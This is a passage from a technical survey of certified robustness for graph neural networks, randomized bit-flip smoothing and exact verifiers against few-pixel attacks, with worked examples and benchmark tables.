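Both methods work only if small parts of the input are enough to identify the class. This is often true of photographs, where many pixels contain overlapping information. But if the class depends on whether two particular bits are equal, the two bits may fall into different groups, and a random mask that shows 45 of 784 positions includes both only about 0.3 percent of the time.

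### Voting on graphs

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) applies deterministic voting to graphs by dividing the edges into T groups. A hash function turns the labels of an edge's two nodes into a random-looking number, which determines the edge's group. Because the group depends only on those labels, adding or deleting an edge doesn't move any other edge to a different group. Each group's edges, with all the nodes and their features, form a subgraph. Unlike FPA, AGNNCert uses one graph neural network, trained on the original graphs and their subgraphs, for every vote.

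Changing an edge affects one subgraph and so at most one vote. Adding a node can affect more votes, because its edges can fall into many groups. A second version of AGNNCert replaces each edge with two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges into the same group. Information travels along these edges, so a node can influence others in only one subgraph. An added node then changes at most one vote, however many edges it has. For whole-graph classification, each subgraph also leaves out the nodes that belong to other groups.

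The first version counts every edge attached to an added, deleted or altered node as a change, while the second counts the node as one change. Both versions correctly classified and certified about 70 percent of nodes against 200 changes and about 60 percent of whole graphs against 10 changes. A vote among T subgraphs can certify at most T/2 changes, so the result for 200 changes requires at least 400 subgraphs, more than the default settings of 30 and 300.

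In three of the four datasets used for node classification, a node has three to six edges on average. With 400 subgraphs, such a node has no edges in nearly all of them, so the network has to classify it from its features alone. The large radius therefore probably reflects how informative those features are more than how well the network can use a corrupted graph.

With the default type of neural network, AGNNCert lowered clean accuracy by at most six percentage points across eight datasets, and on some it didn't lower it at all. Li and Wang also compared its running time with that of Bi-RS, a certificate based on classifying 50,000 randomly altered graphs. On Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers, AGNNCert took about 7 seconds, Bi-RS took 28 minutes and the undefended neural network took 0.01 seconds.

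*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the guarantee to cover tampering with the training graphs by training a separate classifier for each group, as FPA does.

The AGNNCert proof limits how far a changed node can influence other nodes. It doesn't protect a node if the attacker alters that node's own features, because those features appear in every subgraph used to classify it and can change all the votes. For example, the guarantee doesn't cover a fraudster who edits the profile of the account being examined.

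## Certificates from random bit flips

A defender can overwrite some positions with random values instead of hiding them. For binary inputs, the defender makes many copies of the input, flips each bit independently with probability β, classifies the copies and returns the class with the most votes. Random masking and random flipping are both forms of randomized smoothing, which certifies a vote over randomly corrupted copies.

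The argument used for masking gives a poor certificate here. Suppose β = 0.2, the top class has 95 percent of the votes and an attacker flips one bit. A noisy copy shows that bit's original value with probability 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it. Subtracting the difference, 0.6, from 0.95 leaves 0.35, which is not a majority.

Before the attack, the noisy inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes have a total probability of 5 percent. Flipping one bit makes any noisy input at most four times as likely (0.8/0.2), so this total can rise to at most 20 percent, and the top class keeps at least 80 percent of the votes. Lee and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a certificate for any number of changes.

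### The worst possible classifier

Let x be the original input, x′ the attacked input and p the top class's share of the votes on x. The certificate uses no information about the network except p, so it must hold for every classifier with share p on x, including the one with the lowest share on x′.

Finding this worst classifier requires comparing how likely each noisy input is under x and under x′. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, observed that only the r attacked positions matter. Everywhere else the two inputs agree, so the noise has the same effect on both and cancels out of the comparison. The calculation then takes four steps:

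1. Group all possible noisy inputs by q, the number of attacked positions at which they differ from x.
2. Compute each group's probability under both inputs. It is C(r, q) β^q (1 − β)^(r−q) under x and C(r, q) β^(r−q) (1 − β)^q under x′. The ratio of the first to the second is ((1 − β)/β)^(r−2q).
3. Starting with the highest ratio, let the worst classifier vote for the top class in one group after another, until these votes have a total probability of p under x. It may use only part of the last group.
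4. Add up the probability of the same votes under x′. If the total is more than one half, the top class keeps its majority.

Groups with a high ratio come first because they are common among copies of x and rare among copies of x′. Votes in these groups count fully towards p, but the attack removes most of them.

The table shows the calculation for β = 0.2 and p = 0.95. The last two columns give the votes for the top class.

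| Attacked bits | Bits that differ from x | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Votes under x | Votes under x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| | | | **Total** | **0.95** | **0.80** |
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | **Total** | **0.95** | **0.35** |

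If an attacker flips one bit, the top class keeps at least 80 percent of the votes. With two flips, it may have only 35 percent, so the certified radius is 1.

Certifying more bits requires a larger share of the votes. With β = 0.2, the share has to exceed these values:

| Attacked bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share needed | 0.875 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

These values never reach 1, whereas masking has a radius beyond which even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that random flips can turn any input into any other, so the top class can truly have every vote only if the network chooses that class on every possible input.

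### The Neyman–Pearson lemma and the knapsack

The third step of the calculation comes from the lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose a statistician sees one noisy input and has to decide whether it came from x or x′. The lemma identifies which of the tests that recognise copies of x with probability p least often mistakes a copy of x′ for a copy of x. This test answers "x" when the likelihood ratio is above a threshold and, if necessary, answers at random when the ratio equals the threshold. Replacing the answer "x" with a vote for the top class turns this test into the worst classifier.

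Chen and colleagues describe the same calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy input is an item whose weight is its probability under x and whose value is its probability under x′. The goal is to pack a total weight of exactly p with the lowest total value, and items can be split. The best strategy is to start with the items that have the lowest ratio of value to weight. If a packing left out an item with a low ratio and included one with a higher ratio, exchanging equal weights of the two would lower the total value. In the two-bit example, the ratios are 1/16, 1 and 16.

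The greedy packing describes a classifier that has share p on x and exactly the calculated share on x′. The certificate is therefore tight, meaning that no certificate using only p can guarantee a larger share on x′. More information about the network might allow a larger guarantee.

Many networks give each noisy input a single label, and the bound is tighter if the worst-case classifier can't split an input between classes. Suppose an input has only two bits, β is 0.2 and the top class has at least 95 percent of the votes. The four possible noisy inputs have weights of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the top class's share must be 0.96 or 1. Its lowest possible share after two flips is then 0.36 instead of 0.35. Calculating this stricter bound can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues use the fractional version, which allows splitting, in all their experiments.

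### How much the certificate misses

Lee and colleagues tested the certificate on MNIST digits with every pixel rounded to black or white. They estimated each vote from 100,000 noisy copies and used a 99.9 percent confidence limit. The mean certified radius was 3.46 pixels. A certificate based on Gaussian noise, the usual choice for l2 changes, gave 1.80 for the same network.

They also searched every change of one or two pixels to find out how robust the smoothed classifier really was.

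| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

The certificate misses few of the images that are robust to one-pixel changes, but many of those that are robust to two-pixel changes. The worst-case classifier is a mathematical construction that a trained network is unlikely to resemble.

Information about the classifier's structure can close this gap. Lee and colleagues predicted a property of molecules from 1,024 binary features, using a decision tree that tests each feature at most once. This structure let them compute the exact worst-case vote share by working up from the leaves. The exact and general lower limits on this share differed by an average of 0.36 for one changed feature and 0.40 for two. Such a difference can easily determine whether the top class keeps its majority.

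The method also works for inputs with many possible values if the noise replaces values with random alternatives. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues certified 53.8 percent of images against one changed colour value and 17.6 percent against seven. Random masking later did much better, probably for the reason given in the previous section.

Lee and colleagues grouped the noisy inputs by how many positions differed from x and from x′ across the whole input, which could produce up to (d + 1)² groups for an input with d positions. For ImageNet, the calculation took about four days for each radius and noise level, although the results apply to any image of that size. Bojchevski and colleagues considered only the r attacked positions, which reduced the number of groups to r + 1 for bits and 2r + 1 for inputs whose positions can take more than two values. They got the same certified accuracies in 2.5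 milliseconds, not counting the time to classify the noisy copies.

### Why equal flip rates ruin sparse data

Most possible edges in a graph don't exist. Cora-ML, the graph of scientific papers from the previous section, has 2,810 papers with an average of about six links each. Flipping every possible edge with a probability of 1 percent would delete 1 percent of the links but add about 28 random ones to each paper, so most of the links in the network's input would be noise. Yet even this flip rate is too low for a useful certificate, because certifying a prediction against a single flip would require more than 99.5 percent of the votes.

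Bojchevski and colleagues therefore flip bits at two rates, turning a 0 into a 1 with probability p₊ and a 1 into a 0 with probability p₋. A graph can keep its general structure if p₊ is tiny, even when p₋ is large. The certificate also has two radii, one for the 1s an attacker adds and another for the 1s the attacker deletes.

The calculation is the same as before, except that the probability of a flip now depends on the bit's value. An attack that adds *a* ones and deletes *b* ones still produces only *a* + *b* + 1 groups. For example, suppose p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 and the top class has 95 percent of the votes.

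| Attack | Noisy bit | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Votes under x | Votes under x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a one | 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Delete a one | 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| | | | **Total** | **0.95** | **0.92** |
| Add a one | 0 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Add a one | 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | **Total** | **0.95** | **0.58** |

Deleting a one from the input does little damage because the noise often deletes it anyway. An added one survives in 40 percent of the noisy copies, while without the addition a one would rarely appear in that position. With the same 95 percent of the votes, the certificate covers up to four deletions but only one addition.

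Bojchevski and colleagues tested the method on the words in each Cora-ML paper's abstract, represented as 2,879 bits, of which fewer than 2 percent are 1. They used a standard graph neural network and a million noisy copies. The table gives the maximum certified radius, averaged over all nodes.

| Method | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Random masking, 20 percent visible | 2.01 | 2.01 |
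| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate rates increased both radii, though the radius for deletions grew much more. Noise that only deletes words (last row) gives the largest radius for deletions but loses most of the gain for additions.

A certificate against deletions can be useful even if attackers mostly make additions. Suppose an attacker adds five edges to a graph before the defender sees it. Deleting those five edges would recover the clean graph, so if the certificate covers five deletions, the added edges cannot have changed the network's prediction.

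Edges were harder to certify than words, and added edges were the hardest. Most papers have few links, so a few new links to papers on another topic can easily change the prediction. Of the three networks tested, GAT was the most robust to changed words, while APPNP was the most robust to changed edges. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three was "really robust", especially to changes in the graph's structure.

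### Inputs that mix bits and continuous values

Some attackers can change several kinds of data at once. Bojchevski and colleagues cover joint attacks on edges and words by giving each its own rates and radii and forming a group for every pair of flip counts. This method doesn't work if part of the input is continuous, such as an image that accompanies a text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate for this case, using random token replacement in the discrete part and Gaussian noise in the continuous part.

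Certifying the binary and continuous parts separately and then combining the results can give a false guarantee. Suppose the top class has 95 percent of the votes. Flipping one bit with β = 0.2 lowers its worst-case share by 15 points, to 80 percent. Moving the continuous part by 1.2 times the standard deviation of its noise instead lowers the share by 28 points, to 67 percent. Subtracting both losses from 95 percent leaves 52 percent, but the true worst-case share after both changes is only 44 percent, because the worst classifier for the joint attack can use both parts of each noisy input together.

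The standard argument also has a technical problem with discrete inputs because their likelihood ratio takes only a few values. The total probability of the groups therefore rises in jumps as the threshold moves, and usually no threshold gives exactly p, so the worst classifier has to use part of a group. This is hard to combine with the Gaussian certificate, which relies on a single threshold.

Gaussian noise solves this problem when the two parts share one likelihood ratio. The joint ratio is the product of the discrete and continuous ratios, and the continuous factor spreads each discrete group over a smooth range of values. No joint value has positive probability, so exactly one threshold t gives the share p. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, s the l2 distance that the attacker moves the continuous part, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal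 distribution. For each noisy discrete input z, let γ(z) be its probability under the attacked input divided by its probability under the original. The threshold then satisfies

Σ over z of P(z | x) · Φ( s/(2σ) + (σ/s)(log t − log γ(z)) ) = p

A computer can find t by bisection. To get the worst-case share, it replaces P(z | x) with P(z | x′) and subtracts s/σ inside Φ. It does this for every permitted discrete change, or for one representative change if the noise affects all tokens alike, and takes the lowest share.

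Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe combinations of text and images. They selected memes whose text and image each looked safe alone but not together, and compared the methods on 100 examples that at least one method could certify. The image radii are measured in l2 distance and the text budgets in tokens.

| Method | Image radius | Tokens added at the end | Tokens replaced anywhere |
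|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 | 1.02 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 | 0.33 |

The hybrid image radius of 3.76 holds even if the attacker also adds one token. Joint protection therefore reduced the radii only slightly for added tokens, but by two thirds for replaced tokens. Delattre and colleagues point out that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a large radius may not be desirable.

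These radii also depend on an extremely sensitive filter, which flags an input if a noisy copy has more than a 0.0046 percent chance of looking unsafe, instead of requiring a majority. The threshold comes from Chen and colleagues, who certified text-only filters. When they raised it to 10 percent in six representative tests, the mean certified radius fell to zero.

Delattre and colleagues also tested the method on census data with a linear classifier. When the attacker could change only the numerical features, certified accuracy was above 30 percent at l2 distances up to 1.9. When the attacker could also change two categories, the method certified nothing beyond a distance of 0.75.

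### The cost of sampling

Once the likelihood ratios are easy to compute, almost all the remaining time goes into classifying noisy copies. Large radii require vote shares very close to 1, which only a large sample can establish. The table shows the largest possible radius for bit flips with β = 0.2 and a 99.9 percent confidence limit, if the classifier assigns every sampled copy to the top class.

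| Noisy copies | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest certified radius | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Sampling ten times as many copies adds only two or three bits to the certified radius, and fewer when the votes are less one-sided. Chen and colleagues found that reducing the sample from a million copies to 10,000 lowered the mean radius from 1.63 to 1.37 tokens in their six tests. Computing time still matters for large models. The hybrid certificate took about 500 seconds per input with 10,000 copies on one high-end graphics processor.

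One proposal avoids most of this work by accepting a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a cheap proxy:

1. Collect a few hundred clean inputs like those the system will receive, and run the full certificate on each of them. The inputs need no labels.
2. Let the proxy approve an input if the network's score for the predicted class, measured on one noisy copy, is above a threshold.
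3. Count how often the proxy approves an input that the full certificate rejected. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps these cases rare enough.
4. In normal use, run only the proxy. The system still classifies 50 noisy copies to make its prediction.

The third step has to allow for an attacker who makes approval more likely. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested l2 changes to images and insertions into text, but the same reasoning applies to bit flips. With β = 0.2, one attacked bit can quadruple the probability of approval. To keep false approvals below 5 percent under attack, the false approval rate on clean inputs must stay below 1.25 percent for one attacked bit and below 0.08 percent for three. A calibration set of 500 inputs is too small to confirm the lower rate, because the method adds one hypothetical error to the count as a precaution, and one error in 501 is 0.2 percent.

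The next table compares the options for a standard ImageNet network at an l2 radius of 0.14 and a permitted error rate of 5 percent.

| Method | Images certified | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, with the full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy's measured error rate was 2.3 percent, but it became less useful at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 29.0 percent of images, compared with 54.7 percent for the full certificate.

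A full certificate holds for each input individually, apart from the small risk of an unlucky sample. The proxy guarantees only that, on average over inputs, calibration sets and random noise, an attacker can both change the prediction and get the proxy's approval on at most 5 percent of future inputs. The combined method has the same weaker guarantee because it accepts all the proxy's approvals without checking them.

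The 5 percent is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 29 percent of images, the guarantee allows about one in six of these approvals to be false, although the measured error rate at that radius was only 0.26 percent of all images. The error rate may also exceed 5 percent for a particular class. The guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs resemble the calibration set, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses images on which the proxy tends to fail.

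## Proving robustness of a trained network exactly

Smoothing certificates apply to a vote over the network's predictions on many altered copies of an input. A verifier instead analyses the trained network without changing it, so the network keeps its speed and accuracy. To prove that the network is robust to changes to at most k pixels of an input, the verifier has to show that the margin stays positive everywhere in the l0 ball of radius k around that input.

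A verifier is sound if it never certifies a vulnerable input as robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any input is robust. Fast methods are usually sound but incomplete, so exact verifiers use them for the easy cases and search the rest exhaustively.

### Bounding every neuron

The usual fast method is bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every input in the l0 ball. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the network is robust on the input at the center of the ball.

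For each neuron, the verifier finds two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum before its ReLU, so both functions equal that sum. The ReLU itself needs an approximation. If its input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output never exceeds the straight line

u(z − l) / (u − l)

This line is exact at both ends of the range and too high in between. A wider range produces a larger error, which carries over into later layers.

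To get the limits themselves, the verifier has to minimise and maximise linear functions over the l0 ball. Suppose the function is g(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ and entry i can take values from aᵢ to bᵢ. Changing that entry lowers g by at most

cᵢ = max( wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ), wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) )

As in the six-bit linear classifier, the effects of different entries add up, so the minimum is g(x) minus the k largest values of cᵢ. For colour images, the verifier first adds up the effects of each pixel's three channels. It computes the maximum the same way.

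Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, work through a small network whose three inputs range from −1 to 1. One neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, which is 3.95 at the original input (−0.3, 0, 0.65). Changing x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone can lower this value by up to 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. If at most two inputs can change, the neuron's lower bound is 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6. A verifier that ignored this limit would subtract all three amounts and get −12. The lower bound on the network's output is 0.05 with the limit and −1 without it, so the verifier must account for the limit to prove that the output stays positive.

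### The convex hull of an l0 ball

Linear bounds suit convex sets, but the l0 ball is not convex. A verifier that uses linear bounds in effect analyses the ball's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This loses no precision when minimising a linear function, because a linear function has the same minimum over a closed and bounded set as over its convex hull.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved what this hull looks like. They measure each change as a fraction of the distance to the limit in the same direction. If a pixel ranges from 0 to 1, moving it from 0.8 to 0.4 gives a fraction of one half, and so does moving it from 0.8 to 0.9. The convex hull consists of all valid inputs whose fractions add up to at most k. In geometric terms, it is the intersection of two shapes:

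- the bounding box, which contains all valid inputs
- a stretched version of the l1 ball, which contains all points whose fractions sum to at most k, including points outside the valid range.

For binary inputs, the stretched ball is the ordinary l1 ball within the valid range. The point (0.5, 0.5), which ruled out convexity in the first section, lies in the hull for k = 1 because its two fractions sum to 1. For colour images, each pixel contributes the largest fraction among its channels to the sum.

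Every input in the l0 ball belongs to the intersection, since it has at most k nonzero fractions and none exceeds 1. For the other direction, it is enough to check the corners of the intersection, which cannot lie midway between two other points in it. If two fractions at a point are strictly between 0 and 1, we can raise one and lower the other by the same small amount, or do the reverse, and the point lies midway between the two results. If only one fraction is strictly between 0 and 1, the sum is not a whole number, so it is below k and that fraction can move slightly in both directions. Every fraction at a corner is therefore 0 or 1, and at most k of them are 1, so the corner is in the l0 ball.

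In high dimensions, the stretched l1 ball has almost the same volume as the hull. With three inputs and a budget of two, its volume is 60 percent larger than the hull's. With 20 inputs, the formula of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen gives an excess of 0.002 percent, and for five changes to a 784-pixel image the excess is less than one part in 10⁷⁰.

The stretched ball gives much worse bounds than the other set. A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners of the stretched ball are long, thin spikes. These spikes determine the bound even though they contain almost no volume. At the tip of a spike, the entire budget goes into one pixel, which moves k times as far as its valid range allows. The verifier therefore has to subtract k times the largest effect instead of the sum of the k largest effects. If one pixel has an effect of 5 and all others have an effect of 1, the verifier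 subtracts 25 instead of 9 for a budget of five pixels.

The table compares the limits for the neuron in the example. The last column shows how far the ReLU's upper line lies above its true output at the original input.

| Set | Lower limit | Upper limit | ReLU error |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 ball or its convex hull | −10.6 | 9.55 | 2.9 |
| Bounding box | −12 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Stretched l1 ball | −19.15 | 9.95 | 3.9 |

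The sorted bound is exact for a linear function, but the ReLU errors remain and are often too large for a proof. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound on eight networks with one pixel allowed to change, using the first 100 images for each. On a fully connected MNIST network, it verified 94 of the 97 robust images. On three convolutional MNIST networks, it verified between 36 and 57 of about 94 robust images. On each of the other four networks, including the one for CIFAR-10, it verified none of the 61 to 94 robust images.

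### Checking many pixel sets together

A verifier can get tighter bounds by dividing the l0 ball into smaller parts. The simplest way is to verify each set of k pixels separately. Only k pixels can change in each part, so bound propagation is much more precise, but a 784-pixel image has 16 billion sets of four pixels and 320 trillion sets of six.

Many of these checks are unnecessary. If a network withstands any change to a block of 50 pixels, it also withstands any change to five pixels within that block. The verifier therefore needs a covering design, which is a collection of blocks such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them.

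For example, seven blocks of three cover all 21 pairs of seven positions:

{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 7}

A verifier with a budget of two changed pixels could check these seven blocks instead of 21 pairs. Larger blocks reduce the number of checks further, but each check is more likely to fail because more pixels can change.

Calzone, a verifier that Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, balances these two effects as follows:

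1. Sample random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels. Record how often bound propagation succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Use these estimates to choose the sequence of block sizes with the lowest predicted total time.
3. Cover the image with blocks of the first size and run bound propagation on each, allowing all its pixels to take any value.
4. If a block fails, cover it with smaller blocks and check those.
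5. If a block of only k pixels fails, use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). This describes the network by linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that may be on or off, and searches for an adversarial example exhaustively.

Finding the smallest covering design is an unsolved problem for most sizes. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Calzone's designs had on average 4 times as many blocks as the best general lower bound for four pixels, and 8.4 times as many for five.

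Their own verifier, CoVerD, takes smaller designs from finite geometry. The seven-block example is one of these. Such designs exist only for certain numbers of positions, which don't include 784, so CoVerD starts with a design that is too large and deletes the surplus positions. Deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the example leaves

{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4}, {1}, {2}, {1, 3}

The blocks still cover every pair among the remaining four positions. Blocks with a single position contain no pairs, so the verifier can skip them and check only the other four.

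For five-pixel changes to an MNIST image, one design starts with 1,508,598 positions and about as many blocks, each containing 88,741 positions. Deleting the surplus positions leaves an average of 46 pixels per block, and the blocks together cover all 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The original design would take up 124 gigabytes, so CoVerD creates one block at a time and deletes its surplus positions immediately.

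The running time depends on the block sizes, which vary. Shapira and colleagues proved that the mean and variance of these sizes don't depend on which positions CoVerD deletes, so CoVerD can predict the running time of each candidate design without constructing it. On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four-pixel changes and 5.1 times as fast for five-pixel changes. Calzone's developers had not attempted six-pixel changes, but CoVerD verified some images against them within 42 minutes.

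Both verifiers check more than they need to, because they allow every pixel in a block to change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this check with the sorted bound, which lets larger blocks pass because the network has to withstand changes to any five pixels in a block of 46, for example, instead of all 46. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the new version was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was slower only on some images that both versions finished within minutes.

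### FocusBranch

In CoVerD, each block must contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues released in November 2026, requires only some of them to be in the block. It divides the l0 ball into nodes, each defined by a focus set of pixels and a level l. A node contains every input in the ball with at most k − l changed pixels outside the focus set. If the attacker uses all k changes, at least l of them must be inside the focus set.

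With a budget of five pixels, a node at level 0 with an empty focus set covers the whole l0 ball. A node at level 1 with pixel 100 as its focus set covers every change to pixel 100 and up to four others. A node at level 5 with a focus set of 46 pixels is one of CoVerD's blocks.

FocusBranch adjusts the sorted bound slightly by first taking the l largest effects within the focus set, then the k − l largest among all remaining pixels. For example, if an image has eight pixels, the budget k is 4, and the node has focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level l = 2, FocusBranch takes the two largest effects among pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, then the two largest among all remaining pixels.

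| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the focus set | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Largest effect | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Over the whole l0 ball, the four pixels with the largest effects are 2, 4, 5 and 6, and their effects add up to 22. The node allows only two changes outside the focus set, so its worst case is pixels 1, 7, 2 and 4, with a total of 17. If the linear lower function is 20 at the original image, the bound is −2 for the whole ball and 3 for the node, so bound propagation can prove the node safe but not the ball. FocusBranch uses the same calculation for the neurons in earlier layers, which also makes their ReLU approximations tighter.

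When the bound for a node isn't positive, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more pixels than the level requires, a covering design splits it into smaller focus sets at the same level. The node above has three children, with focus sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, which together contain every pair of the original four pixels.
- If the size of the focus set equals the level, FocusBranch adds one pixel to the set and raises the level by one. It creates one child for each pixel outside the set. A node with focus set {1, 3} and level 2 has six children in the eight-pixel image.

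The second kind of split can rule out many sets early. Suppose FocusBranch starts with the whole l0 ball of an MNIST image, the first check fails, and it creates 784 nodes with one focus pixel each. If it proves 700 of them safe, no pair that includes one of those 700 pixels needs another check. This leaves 3,486 of the original 306,936 pairs, all among the other 84 pixels.

Neither splitting method is always faster, so FocusBranch first samples nodes with different levels and focus-set sizes. It measures how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes, then chooses the starting level and sequence of sizes with the lowest predicted time. If the bound still fails at a level-k node with exactly k focus pixels, no further split is possible and FocusBranch uses MILP. The method is complete if the MILP solver is, although it can run out of time.

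On one fully connected network with a budget of five, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 images. It verified 56 when it always started at the highest level and 49 when it always started with the whole ball.

### From three to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with 100 images per network. They discarded images that σ-zero could break and gave each verifier 30 minutes per image. The table shows totals across all 11 networks.

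| Changed pixels | Images not known to be breakable | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the sorted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The comparison included the original CoVerD only for five pixels, where it verified 100 of the 740 images. The earlier tools might do better with more time, since their developers had allowed five hours per image. FocusBranch can also process many nodes together on a graphics processor, which the improved CoVerD cannot do. On convolutional networks, the planner rarely chose a lower starting level, so much of the gain there probably comes from this parallel processing.

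The attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the proofs give a lower bound. With three changed pixels, the two bounds meet at 85.5 percent of the 1,100 cases. The range is 76.3 to 77.2 percent for four pixels, 58.3 to 67.3 percent for five and 33.4 to 58.7 percent for six. The growing gap consists of images for which σ-zero found no attack and FocusBranch found no proof.

These networks have between 384 and 4,504 neurons, far fewer than the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in the earlier attack experiments. Deng and colleagues also tested two harder networks, using ten images for each and allowing only three pixels to change. FocusBranch verified 8 of 9 candidates on an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, taking an average of 13 minutes per verified image. It verified 4 of 5 on a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons. Colour images are harder to verify because each changed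 pixel alters three inputs.

### Binarized networks as Boolean formulas

Proofs about ordinary networks can also fail because of rounding. A verifier usually uses exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds the result of each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that attackers can use this difference to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier has certified as robust.

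Binarized neural networks largely avoid this problem. Their weights are 1 or −1, sometimes also 0, and each hidden neuron outputs a single bit. This makes them fast and small enough for simple devices. It also means that a logical formula can describe them exactly, as Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*.

Consider a neuron with three input bits that outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 1. Write ¬x₂ for the opposite of x₂, which equals 1 − x₂. Adding 1 to both sides turns the condition into

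x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" are true. Every neuron in a binarized network reduces to such a count, even with a bias and a rescaled sum.

Standard solvers for Boolean formulas work with "and", "or" and "not", so Narodytska and colleagues translate each count into these operations. They introduce a variable r(i, j), which is true if at least j of the first i statements are true. This happens if at least j of the first i − 1 statements are already true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and statement i is true as well:

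r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (statement i and r(i − 1, j − 1))

The complete formula encodes all the neurons and requires that the input be a permitted change to the original and that the network misclassify it. If a solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is robust to the permitted changes on the original input.

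A limit on the Hamming distance fits this scheme directly, because it is another count. For an original input of (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) and a budget of two flips, the condition is

¬x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ + ¬x₄ + x₅ + ¬x₆ ≤ 2

Each term is 1 if the attacker has flipped that bit and 0 otherwise. If several bits store the brightness or colour of one pixel, the formula needs an extra variable per pixel, which is true when any of that pixel's bits has changed. The formula then counts how many of these variables are true.

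Narodytska and colleagues tested only l-infinity changes, using 200 images from each of three versions of MNIST. On the standard version, with a limit of one grey level, the Boolean encoding determined whether the network was robust for 180 images, and an integer-programming encoding did so for 130.

### EEV and its l-infinity results

Translating counts into elementary logic produces very large formulas. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, note that a few hundred neurons can require millions of variables. Jia and Rinard's system, EEV, avoids this by using a solver that works with counts directly.

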